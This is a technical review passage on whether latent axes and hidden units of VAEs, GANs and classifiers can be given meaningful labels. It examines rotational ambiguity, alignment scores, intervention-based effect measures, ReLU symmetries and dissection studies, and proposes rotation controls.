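The alignment score can detect a rotation. Suppose a code has two axes and a neuron follows only the first. After a 45° rotation, the regression gives both axes equal weight, and the neuron's score drops from 1 to 0. Higgins and colleagues point out that the usual comparisons between networks and brains, such as how much of the neurons' variance the whole code explains, can't distinguish between codes that differ by an invertible linear transformation.

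The β-VAEs scored higher than every alternative (p < 0.01 in each case). The alternatives were plain autoencoders, ordinary VAEs, PCA, ICA, two kinds of face classifier, and the active appearance model, which describes faces through 80 hand-placed landmarks. The researchers also estimated a ceiling by scoring small subsets of the neurons against all 159. The β-VAEs' scores did not differ reliably from this ceiling (p = 0.43), which is below 1 because many of the neurons have similar preferences.

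Ordinary VAEs also have diagonal posteriors, so their lower scores suggest that a diagonal posterior isn't enough to produce this match. But the researchers chose the β-VAEs by UDR and the ordinary VAEs by ELBO. Across the 400 β-VAEs, UDR had a correlation of 0.96 with the alignment score, and the relationship also held among models with the same β. Choosing the ordinary VAEs by UDR too might therefore have narrowed the gap.

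The score also favours models with many unused axes. A neuron that depends equally on 12 axes scores 0 in a model with only those 12, but about 0.36 if the model has another 38 axes that carry no information. Higgins and colleagues allowed for this by adding a random baseline as sparse as the trained β-VAEs. It scored significantly lower than they did, so the unused axes can't account for the whole result.

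### Mixing the neurons or mixing the code

Higgins and colleagues ran a control that is close to a test of rotation. They made artificial neurons, each a weighted average of the 159 real ones, and computed the alignment scores again. The β-VAEs' scores fell almost to the random baseline, so their axes match individual neurons much better than they match mixtures of neurons.

However, the mixing wasn't a rotation. The researchers drew the weights from a Gaussian, took their absolute values and scaled them to add up to 1, so each artificial neuron is a positively weighted average of all the real ones. If the real neurons were uncorrelated, any two artificial ones would have a correlation of about 0.64. The artificial neurons are therefore much more alike than the real ones, which alone could make them harder to match to separate axes.

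The control also mixes the neurons and leaves the β-VAE's code unchanged. A more direct test for labelling would be to keep the real neurons, randomly rotate the active axes of each β-VAE and refit the regressions. The scores would probably fall, because a neuron that follows one axis of the original code must depend on several axes of the rotated one. Comparing this drop with the differences between models would show how much of the β-VAEs' advantage is due to the orientation of their axes.

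### Do the matched axes have clear names?

An axis that matches a neuron may not match a word, so Higgins and colleagues asked 300 people to name 11 axes from traversals. For each axis, participants saw two different faces transformed in the same way and chose from 16 labels, such as "age", "smiling" and "hair length", or "none of the above".

On average, 32.1% of participants chose the most popular label for an axis, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% to 70.5% across the 11 axes and was above 30% for six of them. The researchers named each axis after its most popular label, although on average about two thirds of participants had chosen something else.

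Some of the disagreement was between related labels, including eye distance and eye size, age and hair density, and gender and hair length. The labels may overlap, or the axis may change both properties. Participants had to choose one label, so their answers can't distinguish between these explanations. The survey also included no rows along rotated directions, so we don't know how much participants would have agreed on labels for an arbitrary direction in the same latent space.

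The axes cover only part of what the neurons encode. For only around 10% of the neurons, a single axis explained more than half as much variance as all 50 components of the active appearance model together. The researchers attribute the small number of axes to the small training set and report that a β-VAE trained on a more suitable face dataset found at least twice as many.

The one-to-one matches were still good enough to reconstruct faces. For 62 faces that the models had not seen in training, the researchers predicted the value on each latent axis of a β-VAE from its single best-matching neuron and passed these values to the decoder. Another 300 participants rated the resulting images, which used 12 neurons, as highly as those from an ordinary VAE that used 27, and higher than those from a plain autoencoder that used 30.

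In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, Soulos and Isik (2024) found that human raters could interpret most of the latent axes of their face model, and that the axes also predicted brain activity measured by fMRI. The raters' judgements are more relevant to whether the axes can be labelled, because an ordinary linear regression would predict the brain activity equally well from a rotated code.

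### Interventions on every axis

In the preprint *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) directly measured how each axis affects the decoder's output. They compared six architectures on five datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. Five of the architectures have continuous codes: an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE with β = 4, and FactorVAE, β-TC-VAE and DIP-VAE-II, which penalise dependence between the axes in different ways. The sixth, VQ-VAE, has a discrete code, and sweeping its coordinates had little effect in some cases.

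The researchers swept each axis from −3 to 3, as in a traversal, and measured how much the decoded image changed. They define the effect strength of axis $j$ as

$$\mathrm{CES}(j) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|g(z) - g(\tilde z_j)\|^2\big],$$

where $g$ is the decoder and $\tilde z_j$ is the code with axis $j$ set to a new value. They also computed DCI and MIG from the known factors or, for CelebA, from ten yes-or-no attributes of the face. All the models in the table had ten latent axes.

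| Model | Shapes3D, DCI | Shapes3D, MIG | Shapes3D, mean effect | CelebA, DCI | CelebA, MIG | CelebA, mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 0.669 | 0.035 | 22.8 | 0.099 | 0.004 | 15.9 |
| β-VAE | 0.805 | 0.169 | 18.8 | 0.087 | 0.007 | 14.9 |
| FactorVAE | 0.749 | 0.071 | 21.3 | 0.078 | 0.004 | 14.5 |
| β-TC-VAE | 0.681 | 0.049 | 22.9 | 0.081 | 0.003 | 15.7 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.867 | 0.089 | 19.5 | 0.073 | 0.003 | 15.9 |

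On Shapes3D, the β-VAE has a DCI of 0.805, and separate axes change the hue of the object, the wall and the floor in its traversals. Its MIG is only 0.169, probably because several axes respond to the same factor. This does little harm to labelling, since two axes can share the label "wall colour". The ordinary VAE has a DCI of 0.669, but Roy and colleagues report that several factors change at once in single rows of its traversals.

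On CelebA, every continuous model had a DCI below 0.1 and a MIG of at most 0.007. No axis in these models comes close to detecting just one of the ten attributes. The axes may still have good names, because they could encode continuous properties, such as head angle or lighting, that the attributes don't cover. Some attributes, such as "Male" and "No_Beard", are also strongly correlated, which makes exclusive matches harder. Still, anyone who labels a CelebA axis with one of these attributes based on a few traversals is probably wrong about most of what the axis does.

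The CelebA results also show that effect strength is a poor guide to labels. Moving an axis changed the decoded faces considerably, with average effects of 14.5 to 15.9. On dSprites, the β-VAE had an average effect of only 5.0 but a DCI of 0.305, about three times the DCI of any model on CelebA. The researchers warn that effects aren't comparable across datasets, because colour images allow larger changes than black-and-white shapes. Even within dSprites, effect strength and DCI had a correlation of −0.95 across the five continuous models.

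Roy and colleagues' comparison of β-TC-VAE with the plain VAE is weaker than it looks because both models had the same objective. β-TC-VAE splits the average KL term into three parts: the information that the code carries about the image, the total correlation between axes, and each axis's own divergence from the prior. It normally gives extra weight to total correlation, but Roy and colleagues gave all three parts a weight of 1, so the parts add up to the ordinary KL term. Any difference between the two models therefore comes from random variation or from how the program estimates the parts.

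Roy and colleagues' summary of the best models doesn't fully match their results. On SmallNORB, a set of toy images, they name β-TC-VAE as the best model with a DCI of 0.268, but the ordinary VAE had the same score. On MPI3D, images of an object moved by a robot arm, they name FactorVAE with a MIG of 0.079, but three other models scored higher. They used three seeds per combination, so the low scores on CelebA are more reliable than the ranking of the methods.

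Another of their measures classified every unit as monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single concept, for all architectures and datasets, including the CelebA models with a DCI below 0.1. In an earlier study, the researchers used a measure based on activations and found that only 27% to 59% of units were monosemantic. They attribute the difference to the new measure's reliance on effects. Because the new measure gives every model its highest score, it can't be used to decide which axes to label.

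### Why a strong effect doesn't make an axis special

There is a mathematical reason to expect average effect strength to be uninformative. Suppose we shift each latent axis in turn by the same small amount $\delta$. If $c_j$ is column $j$ of the decoder Jacobian $J$, the image changes by approximately $\delta c_j$, and the squared changes add up to

$$\sum_j \|\delta c_j\|^2 = \delta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(J^\top J).$$

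If we rotate the latent space by $U$ and let the decoder undo the rotation, the Jacobian becomes $JU^\top$, and

$$\mathrm{tr}(UJ^\top J U^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(J^\top J).$$

So the total squared effect, and therefore the average over axes, is the same for every rotation. For example, if two perpendicular columns have lengths 3 and 1, the squared effects per unit step are 9 and 1. After a 45° rotation they are both 5, so the total is still 10. If the original axes were "head angle" and "hair length", each rotated axis would change both, but the average squared effect would be the same.

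The argument applies to small, equal steps, but Roy and colleagues set each axis to values between −3 and 3, so the step size depends on the image's code. For a linear decoder, rotation still doesn't change the total if the average squared step is the same on every axis before and after. A nonlinear decoder may behave differently over such long sweeps. Repeating the sweeps on rotated copies of a trained model is an easy way to test how much this matters.

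Rotation changes how the total is divided among the axes. The division is most uneven when the axes lie along the directions that the decoder stretches most and least, and rotating them away from those directions makes it more even. On dSprites, the standard deviation of the effects across axes was 51% of the mean for the β-VAE and 20% for the ordinary VAE. Better alignment may partly explain this difference, but the two decoders may also stretch the latent space differently, so it would be better to compare the β-VAE with rotated copies of itself. Even then, a very uneven division would be evidence only that the axes follow the directions the decoder stretches most and least, which may not correspond to nameable features.

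### Calibrating the size of the intervention

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) applied similar interventions to tabular data, such as census and bank customer records, in a follow-up study, *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*. They trained five architectures on four tabular datasets and dSprites, with three seeds each.

They no longer swept every axis from −3 to 3, because a fixed range can take an axis far beyond the values the decoder met in training. If an axis has a posterior variance of 0.01, its posterior standard deviation is 0.1, and a value of 3 lies 30 standard deviations from a mean of 0. (Roy and colleagues give 300, apparently by dividing by the variance.) The decoder's response at such a value may be an artefact of extrapolation. The new sweeps cover three standard deviations on either side of the mean, using

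$$\sigma^{\mathrm{eff}}_j = \max\big(\text{spread of the means } \mu_j,\ \text{typical posterior standard deviation}\big).$$

If the decoder is linear over the range of the sweep, the calibrated effect is the fixed-range effect multiplied by $\sigma^{\mathrm{eff}}_j$. The fixed range would therefore overstate the effect of an axis with $\sigma^{\mathrm{eff}}_j = 0.1$ by a factor of ten.

The correction is sensible but should usually be much smaller than that. If the codes of the whole dataset match the prior, each axis has a total variance of 1, which is the variance of the posterior means plus the average posterior variance. The larger of these is at least one half, so $\sigma^{\mathrm{eff}}_j$ is at least about 0.7 when posterior variances are similar across inputs. Roy and colleagues describe values near 0.1 as common under strong KL regularisation, but a stronger KL term pushes posterior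 variances towards 1. Different inputs can have means spread over most of the range from −3 to 3, so a narrow posterior alone doesn't make that range unrealistic for an axis. However, a narrow posterior means that a long sweep can produce combinations of coordinates that no training example has.

The follow-up also measures the average absolute change in the output instead of the squared change, and the trace argument doesn't apply to this measure. Suppose a decoder has two latent axes and two outputs, and each axis changes a different output by 1. The absolute changes add up to 2. After a 45° rotation, each axis changes both outputs by about 0.71, and the total rises to 2.83. Mixing the axes can therefore increase the average effect, so a strong effect is even weaker evidence for a label under this measure.

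Effect strength mostly followed reconstruction quality, and its correlation with reconstruction error across the 75 trained models was −0.886. On the census data, the β-VAE had an average effect of 0.0003, compared with 0.078 for the ordinary VAE, and about twice the reconstruction error. Nine of the 11 statistically significant differences between architectures were in effect strength, and none were in MIG. Effect strength is useful for finding models that ignore their codes, but not for deciding what an axis means.

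The researchers assigned the columns of each table to groups, such as "education" or "employment", and measured how exclusively each axis responded to one group. On this scale from 0 to 1, the architectures averaged only 0.08 to 0.19 on tabular data. As a control, they proposed reassigning the columns to groups at random. This would test whether the groups are meaningful in the model, but testing the axes requires keeping the groups fixed and changing the axes.

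### A control with rotated codes

What a label needs is evidence that one factor is concentrated on one axis. Suppose we change a single factor in the input, such as the position of an object, and the latent code changes by $\Delta z$. The share of the change that falls on the most responsive axis is

$$r = \frac{\max_j (\Delta z_j)^2}{\sum_j (\Delta z_j)^2}.$$

A rotation preserves the length of $\Delta z$, so it doesn't change the denominator, but it generally changes the numerator. Unlike average effect strength, this share can therefore distinguish a trained model's axes from rotated ones.

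A high share needs a baseline, because the best of several axes always has a higher share than a typical one. With two randomly oriented axes, the best axis has an average share of 0.82. With ten, the average is still 0.38. If the code represents the factor along one direction, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between the factor and its best axis. Someone who found such a correlation in a ten-axis model might well label the axis, although a random rotation would often produce one just as strong.

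A control for a trained VAE could work like this:

1. Encode images with known factors or annotations, and keep the active axes.
2. Choose a score that rewards concentration, such as $r$, MIG or the disentanglement part of DCI, and compute it for the original axes.
3. Rotate the active axes at random, for example 999 times, and compute the score again each time. If the score picks the best axis or the best concept, repeat that search for every rotation.
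4. Count how many rotated codes score at least as high as the original. If none of the 999 does, the chance of such a result for a randomly oriented code is at most 1 in 1,000.

The rotations should leave out the passive axes. Including them would spread information over axes that previously carried none, and almost any model with passive axes would then beat its rotated copies. The axes being rotated should also have similar variances, or the rotated codes will no longer match the prior.

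The same idea works for traversals. In a survey like the one by Higgins and colleagues, some rows could follow random directions in the latent space, without the participants knowing which. If people agreed on names for the axis rows much more often than for the random rows, that would be good evidence that the axes are special to human observers, not just in how they score.

Passing the control justifies a claim about only the trained network tested, because training with another seed may not produce the same axis. If the coordinate axes fail the control, they are no better than arbitrary directions for the concepts tested.

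### Labelling a direction instead of an axis

When no single axis matches a label, we can attach the label to a direction fitted to annotated examples. For example, the "glasses" direction is the difference between the average codes of images with and without glasses. If the codes are rotated, this direction rotates with them, and so does one fitted by ordinary linear regression. A direction fitted by the lasso generally doesn't, because the lasso's penalty favours zero weights on the particular axes used.

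Fitting a direction requires enough annotations to rule out accidental matches. On 32 axes, a linear classifier can usually separate 33 images perfectly however they are labelled, so a perfect fit to that few images is not evidence that the direction represents the property. The direction also has to classify images that weren't used to fit it. Moving a latent code along the direction and decoding the result should change the property too, because a direction that predicts whether a face has glasses doesn't necessarily add them.

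Correlated properties are harder to handle. Suppose people with glasses are older on average, so that their mean code differs from that of people without glasses by 1 along a true glasses direction and by 0.5 along a perpendicular age direction. The fitted direction is then about 27° from the true one, and moving along it adds glasses and also makes the person look older. Choosing examples with and without glasses from the same age groups would correct this, but it requires recorded ages.

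Fitting a direction also can't uncover concepts that nobody thought to annotate, though the hope of finding such concepts was one of the attractions of latent axes. Several fitted directions usually don't form a coordinate system. They may overlap, and there may be more concepts than axes, so changing one named property can change others. Each label also applies to a direction rather than a unit, since reading the concept takes a weighted sum of many coordinates.

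### Labelling a subspace

Some concepts, such as orientations arranged in a ring, need a plane instead of a single direction. Two principal components with nearly equal variances also need to be treated as a plane.

One can support such a label by measuring how well position within the plane predicts the factor, and whether movement outside the plane leaves the factor unchanged. Random planes provide the baseline. In a ten-axis code, a random plane contains on average 20% of the squared length of any fixed direction, and the best of many planes contains more. The test again requires annotations, and also a choice of how many dimensions to include. A larger subspace nearly always predicts the factor better but makes the label less precise, and the whole latent space would pass trivially.

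A label for a subspace also doesn't provide a single scale. "Orientation, in this plane" doesn't specify which direction counts as upright or which way the object turns. For a ring, marking a few images with their angles fixes both. Other subspaces may have no natural pair of coordinates.

### Singular vectors of the decoder Jacobian

Researchers can also find candidate directions without annotations. The singular value decomposition writes the decoder Jacobian at a code as $J = LSV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in latent space, the columns of $L$ are the perpendicular changes they cause in the image, and the diagonal entries of $S$ are the sizes of those changes.

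If we rotate the latent space, the columns of $V$ rotate with it, while $L$ and $S$ stay the same. In the earlier example with columns of lengths 3 and 1, a 45° rotation gives

$$J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

up to the sign of the off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvalues are 9 and 1, and its eigenvectors point along the original axes. The singular vectors thus recover the directions that the rotation hid. In a VAE whose Jacobian has perpendicular columns, they coincide with the latent axes at that code.

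Allen describes an application to generative adversarial networks by Ramesh and colleagues (2018), who started from a code and followed the singular vectors of the generator's Jacobian. The images changed in locally disentangled ways along these paths. The same approach can be used on a VAE with a full posterior, whose latent axes have arbitrary orientations.

The method requires access to the decoder, because it differentiates the output with respect to each latent coordinate. The singular values must also differ from one another, as the column lengths must in a linear VAE. The result depends on how one measures changes in the image. With squared differences between pixels, changing the colour of a large background counts for more than adding a smile, and a different measure could produce different directions.

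The main drawback is that the directions are local. In a nonlinear decoder, moving along the first singular vector may turn the head at one code and change the lighting at another, especially where two singular values cross. A path that follows this vector can curve through the latent space, so a label may be right for one part of the path and wrong for a later part. Averaging $J^\top J$ over many codes and taking the eigenvectors of the average gives one fixed set of directions, but this works well only if the local directions roughly agree. A person still has to look at the decoded images and decide whether any of these directions should be labelled.

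## Does the rotational ambiguity reach the decoder's hidden units?

Rotating a VAE's latent space can make the label on a latent axis wrong, but it doesn't affect whether the labels on the decoder's hidden units are correct. The decoder's first layer can cancel the rotation exactly, so every unit after it responds to every image as before. The prior's symmetry is therefore no reason to avoid labelling a convolutional channel. A given channel may still have no meaning that anyone could name, and the evidence on this comes mostly from other kinds of network.

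### The first layer cancels the rotation

Suppose the decoder's first layer computes

$$h = \phi(Wz + b),$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. Now rotate the code to $z' = Uz$ and, as before, replace the weights with $W' = WU^\top$. Then

$$W'z' + b = WU^\top U z + b = Wz + b.$$

Each first-layer unit receives the same input as before, so it produces the same output, and the same holds for every later layer.

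The rotation therefore does not change the labels that dissection assigns. The rotated codes still follow the prior, so over all the images the decoder can generate, each channel has the same activation maps on the same images. Its threshold, masks and overlap with every concept are then also the same. Switching a channel off also has the same effect, because the layers after it have not changed.

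With a full-covariance posterior, even the encoder's hidden units stay the same. Suppose the encoder's last layer is linear and outputs the mean $\mu$ and a square matrix $L$, with posterior covariance $LL^\top$. The rotated encoder must output $U\mu$ and $UL$ instead, which requires changing only the weights of that last layer.

### Two latent axes and three hidden units

Take a code $z = (a, h)$ with head angle on the first axis and hair length on the second, and a first layer of three ReLU units. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Let

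$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rotated code consists of the sum and the difference of $a$ and $h$, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The new weights are

$$WU^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.41 & 1.41 \\ 0.71 & -0.71 \\ 0 & 1.41 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Image | Original code | Rotated code | Hidden units in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
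| Starting face | (1, 0.5) | (1.06, 0.35) | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| Same face, longer hair | (1, 1.5) | (1.77, −0.35) | 1, 1.5, 0 |
| Same face, head turned further | (2, 0.5) | (1.77, 1.06) | 3, 0.5, 0.5 |

Lengthening the hair changes both rotated coordinates, so neither can be labelled "hair length". In both models, however, the first hidden unit can be labelled "head angle" and the second "hair length". The third unit responds when head angle exceeds hair length by more than 1. This condition has no everyday name in either model, so rotation makes the unit neither harder nor easier to label.

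Rotation does change the connections between latent axes and hidden units. The first axis feeds the first and third units in the original model, but the first and second in the rotated model. So a claim about a circuit that starts at a latent axis, such as "axis 1 drives unit 3", is as ambiguous as a label on the axis, even when the label on the unit is sound.

### Conditions for the cancellation

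This applies to any trained decoder whose first operation on the code is linear, as it is in common decoders. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) lists the layers of a design taken from Locatello and colleagues. A linear layer turns the code into 256 numbers, ReLU follows, and a second linear layer produces 1,024 numbers, which become 64 channels on a 4 × 4 grid. With ten latent axes, the first layer's weight matrix $W$ has 2,560 entries, and a rotation of the code changes only those entries.

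The rotation also cancels in a convolutional first layer, as long as the same rotation applies at every position. The cancellation fails if the decoder first applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, or if its design forces some entries of $W$ to be zero.

The argument that the decoder's hidden units stay the same holds only for linear changes of the code. It doesn't cover the curved transformations in the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, because no single matrix can reverse them. A decoder that undoes these transformations may well have different hidden units.

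A stronger claim is that training would have been just as likely to produce the rotated model, with the same hidden units. This requires a second condition, that no penalty or optimiser depends on the choice of axes. Ordinary weight decay meets this condition because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 7 for both versions of $W$ above. A penalty on absolute values does not, because their sum rises from 5 to about 5.7.

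If two training runs use the same images and noise, and the second starts from a rotated copy of the first's weights, plain gradient descent keeps the second model a rotated copy of the first at every step. The Adam optimiser breaks this correspondence because it rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its first step moves every weight by about the same amount. For example, if a unit's gradient with respect to its two latent weights is (3, 1), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). In a model rotated by 45°, the gradient is (1.41, 2.83) and the step is again proportional to (1, 1), which is proportional to (1, 0) in the original axes. The second model is then no longer a rotated copy of the first, and the two runs may end with different hidden units.

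The diagonal posterior also favors certain latent axes, but it doesn't make the hidden units any less mixed. Each first-layer unit takes a weighted sum of all the latent coordinates, and the ELBO doesn't require most of those weights to be zero. A hidden unit can therefore thoroughly mix the latent coordinates even when the latent axes are well separated, as the third unit in the example does.

### Why a ReLU layer has axes of its own

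One might expect the same ambiguity to reappear a layer later: rotate the hidden units and let the next layer undo it. The nonlinearity prevents this. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, ask which invertible matrices $A$, applied before the nonlinearity, can be matched by a matrix $B$ applied after it, so that

$$\phi(Ay) = B\,\phi(y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

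For ReLU, a short argument gives the answer. Write $e_j$ for the vector with 1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere.

1. Set $y = -e_j$. ReLU turns it into zero, so $\phi(-Ae_j)$ must be zero as well. Column $j$ of $A$ therefore has no negative entries.
2. Set $y = e_j$. ReLU leaves column $j$ of $A$ as it is, so $B$ has the same column, and $B = A$.
3. Set $y = e_j - te_k$ for a large number $t$. The right-hand side is column $j$ of $A$. If some row of $A$ had positive entries in both column $j$ and column $k$, the left-hand side would be zero in that row while the right-hand side was positive. So each row has only one positive entry.

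An invertible matrix of this kind reorders the units and multiplies each by a positive number. Each unit keeps its label after both changes. The scaling doesn't affect the result of dissection, because each unit's threshold scales with its activations.

Rotating the inputs to a pair of ReLU units by 45° can erase information that the units would otherwise preserve. Without the rotation, inputs of (−1, 1) and (−2, 2) give outputs of (0, 1) and (0, 2). If we first take the sum and difference as before, the inputs become (0, −1.41) and (0, −2.83), and both outputs are (0, 0), so no later layer can distinguish the two cases.

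Godfrey and colleagues obtain the same result for leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, while a sigmoid allows only reordering. Without a nonlinearity, any invertible mixing is possible. They also tested the theory on a small image classifier by applying a matrix to the channels just before a ReLU, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random reorderings with positive scaling did.

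We can still rotate the outputs of a ReLU layer and multiply the next layer's weights by the inverse rotation, so that the network computes the same function. But the rotated values are no longer the outputs of ReLU units, whereas rotated latent coordinates are the code of another VAE with the same architecture.

None of this makes hidden units reproducible across training runs. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one trained classifier to the late layers of another through a connecting layer that could only reorder and rescale channels. Accuracy fell by less than 10% at all but one of the layers they tried. A connecting layer that could also mix channels nearly restored the original accuracy, so the two networks' units only roughly matched, even after reordering and rescaling. A label on a decoder channel applies only to that trained decoder until someone finds a matching channel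 in another.

### Rotating the units of AlexNet

The nonlinearity makes a layer's axes unique, but whether they are meaningful depends on what the network has learned. Bau and colleagues tested this in *Network Dissection* with an AlexNet image classifier that they had trained to recognise scenes. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of its last convolutional layer, conv5, and repeated the whole labelling procedure on the result.

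The fully rotated channels matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, and the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. A later layer could undo the rotation, so the rotated channels were exactly as useful for classifying scenes, and the loss of labels was not caused by a loss of information.

Labelling units requires this kind of evidence. In a random rotation of 256 channels, each new channel mixes all the old ones, and the largest single contribution is typically about 4% of the squared weight. If concepts had been spread over arbitrary directions, this mixing would have made no difference. The fifth of the concepts that remained after rotation gives a rough idea of how many labels the procedure would assign to channels with no special orientation.

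### Layers where rotation does no harm

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the experiment on three newer classifiers and got a different result for each. All three have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. The first, a standard ResNet-50, applies a ReLU after this addition. The second is a ResNet-50 they trained without that ReLU, and the third is ConvNeXt, a later design that also has no activation function there.

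| Classifier | ReLU after the residual addition | Share of interpretable units as the rotation grows |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Falls |
| Modified ResNet-50 | No | Stays level |
| ConvNeXt | No | Rises |

The first two rows fit the theory well. The ReLU makes the units' own axes special, so rotation destroys labels. When the ReLU is removed, nothing in the architecture distinguishes those axes, and random directions can be labelled just as well. The modified network still classified 76.1% of ImageNet images correctly, so a failure to learn doesn't explain its lack of special axes.

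The rise in ConvNeXt is harder to explain. If all directions were equivalent, rotation should have had no effect. The rise means the channels were less nameable than random directions, so something distinguished them. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out regularisation and the training algorithm, either of which could treat individual channels differently. They also found a rise in convolutional layers inside the residual blocks of the modified ResNet-50, and their appendix seems to report the same for the standard ResNet-50.

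There are two reasons to be cautious about the rise. The two networks without the ReLU had far fewer units that matched any concept, whatever the rotation. The curves also show the share of units with a label, whereas the AlexNet result counts distinct concepts. If a rotation turned fifty uninterpretable channels into fifty that all matched "sky", the share would rise but the number of distinct concepts would barely change.

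In a VAE decoder, it is better to record a channel after its nonlinearity. If the decoder has residual connections, the channels that carry the running sum may have no preferred axes, so a label on one could be as arbitrary as a label on a rotated latent axis.

Even where an axis is well defined, one unit can represent several concepts. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) acknowledges that dissection relies on interpretable units emerging during training. In a small pilot test in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), an automated judge looked for a shared concept in the images generated for each of 100 randomly chosen neurons. It found one for 28% of the neurons, and did substantially better for directions found by a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few learned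 features. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*, split a unit that represents several concepts into sub-units by dividing its incoming weights. The sub-units' activations add up exactly to the original activation, and each sub-unit is meant to capture one concept.

### Dissecting the generator of a GAN

Classifiers turn images into labels, so they are an imperfect guide to decoders. The generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN) is more similar to a decoder, because it also turns a random code into an image. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) labelled the channels of generators trained on photographs of rooms, churches and other scenes. They used a segmentation network to mark the objects, because generated images have no human annotations.

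Many channels matched objects. One channel in a generator of dining rooms overlapped with tables at an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, shape and viewpoint. In one layer of a living-room generator, people independently gave a consistent name to 201 of the 512 channels. The automatic procedure assigned a confident label to 154 of these, and raters accepted 149 of those labels as accurate.

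In a generator with 14 convolutional layers, almost no channel in the first layer matched an object. Many channels in layers 4 to 7 did, and from layer 10 onwards the channels matched materials, edges and colours. The first-layer result is expected from the equation for $h$, because a first-layer unit only compares one weighted sum of the code's coordinates with a threshold, so it can be named only if a single direction in the latent space can. Units in later layers can combine many such comparisons. Someone who wants to label a VAE's decoder should probably start with the middle layers.

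Bau and colleagues also intervened on the channels, which addresses Freiesleben's objection that overlap alone doesn't establish a concept's role. Setting 20 of 512 channels to zero removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, depending on which 20 they chose. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. Turning on 20 "door" channels added doors to buildings, particularly where there was already a window, but not to the sky or trees.

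The clearest numbers come from another intervention, in which the researchers picked out by eye 20 channels that tended to be active where images had visible flaws, and switched them off. A standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random channels left it at 43.17. In a separate comparison, people judged the repaired image more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time.

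These results are good evidence that particular channels affect particular objects, but weaker evidence that channels are the right units to label. The interventions acted on sets of 20 channels, and the baseline was 20 other channels, not 20 directions in a rotated layer. The best 20 directions of any kind would remove an object at least as well as the best 20 channels, since the channels are among the candidates. Measuring how much the channels' own axes contribute would require a comparison with rotated layers, which the study doesn't report.

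### Dissecting VAE decoders

Bau and colleagues mention VAEs as a possible application of their method, but little published work has applied it to them. Roy and colleagues credit Conwell and colleagues with a layer-by-layer analysis of visual features in VAEs. The work they cite is titled *Testing relational understanding in text-guided image generation*, which doesn't sound like a study of VAEs, so the citation is poor evidence that such an analysis exists.

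Roy and colleagues intervene on hidden units by copying one unit's activation from another image, and they find less specialisation in the convolutional layers than in the latent code. But their measure of specialisation can't show whether single units are special, because it is high when different factors cause uncorrelated patterns of change across a layer. For example, if two factors change four units by (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), the patterns are uncorrelated, yet every unit responds to both factors.

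In the most detailed study of units in VAE decoders, *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*, McCallum and Grierson (2026) examined RAVE, a VAE that generates audio in real time. They trained three models, on strings, drums and vocals, each with 128 latent axes, and recorded 28 convolutions in each decoder. Using 500 audio clips per property, they computed the rank correlation between each unit's activation and four properties of the sound: pitch, tempo, brightness and the spread of frequencies. They counted a unit as tracking a property if its correlation exceeded the 95th percentile of correlations with shuffled labels.

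On natural recordings, 73% of the units tracked at least three of the four properties, and 59% tracked both pitch and tempo. McCallum and Grierson conclude that the decoder encodes these properties in a distributed, entangled way. If so, a one-word label would be wrong for most units.

However, the threshold is low. The reported ratios put it at a correlation of about 0.09, or less than 1% of the variance in ranks. The average correlations were 0.20 for pitch and tempo, 0.27 for the spread of frequencies and 0.31 for brightness. A unit could follow brightness closely and still pass the threshold for two other properties, especially since such properties tend to vary together in real music. Comparing each unit's strongest correlation with its second strongest, as MIG does for latent axes, would better test whether the unit deserves a single label.

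McCallum and Grierson also measured how well each layer's units together predict each property. The predictions were best in the middle of the decoder, whereas individual units tracked pitch, brightness and frequency spread most strongly near its ends, so the middle layers seem to spread the information over many units. In the GAN generators, the middle layers instead had the most nameable channels, but the two results are hardly comparable because one concerns objects in pictures and the other concerns averages over a sound clip.

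The results were broadly similar in EnCodec, an audio codec that compresses sound into discrete codes and has no Gaussian prior. On natural recordings, its units had average correlations of 0.24 with pitch and 0.20 with tempo. The comparison is only descriptive because it includes just one EnCodec model, but it is consistent with the derivation above, in which the prior's symmetry does not affect the hidden units.

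Shuffling the labels tests only whether a unit follows a property at all, and a random mixture of units might pass that test just as easily. Predictions from whole layers don't help either, because their linear version penalises only the sum of the squared weights and so gives identical results for rotated units. No published study of a VAE decoder's units appears to include a rotation control. The known rotation controls are in experiments on image classifiers by Bau's and Godfrey's groups.

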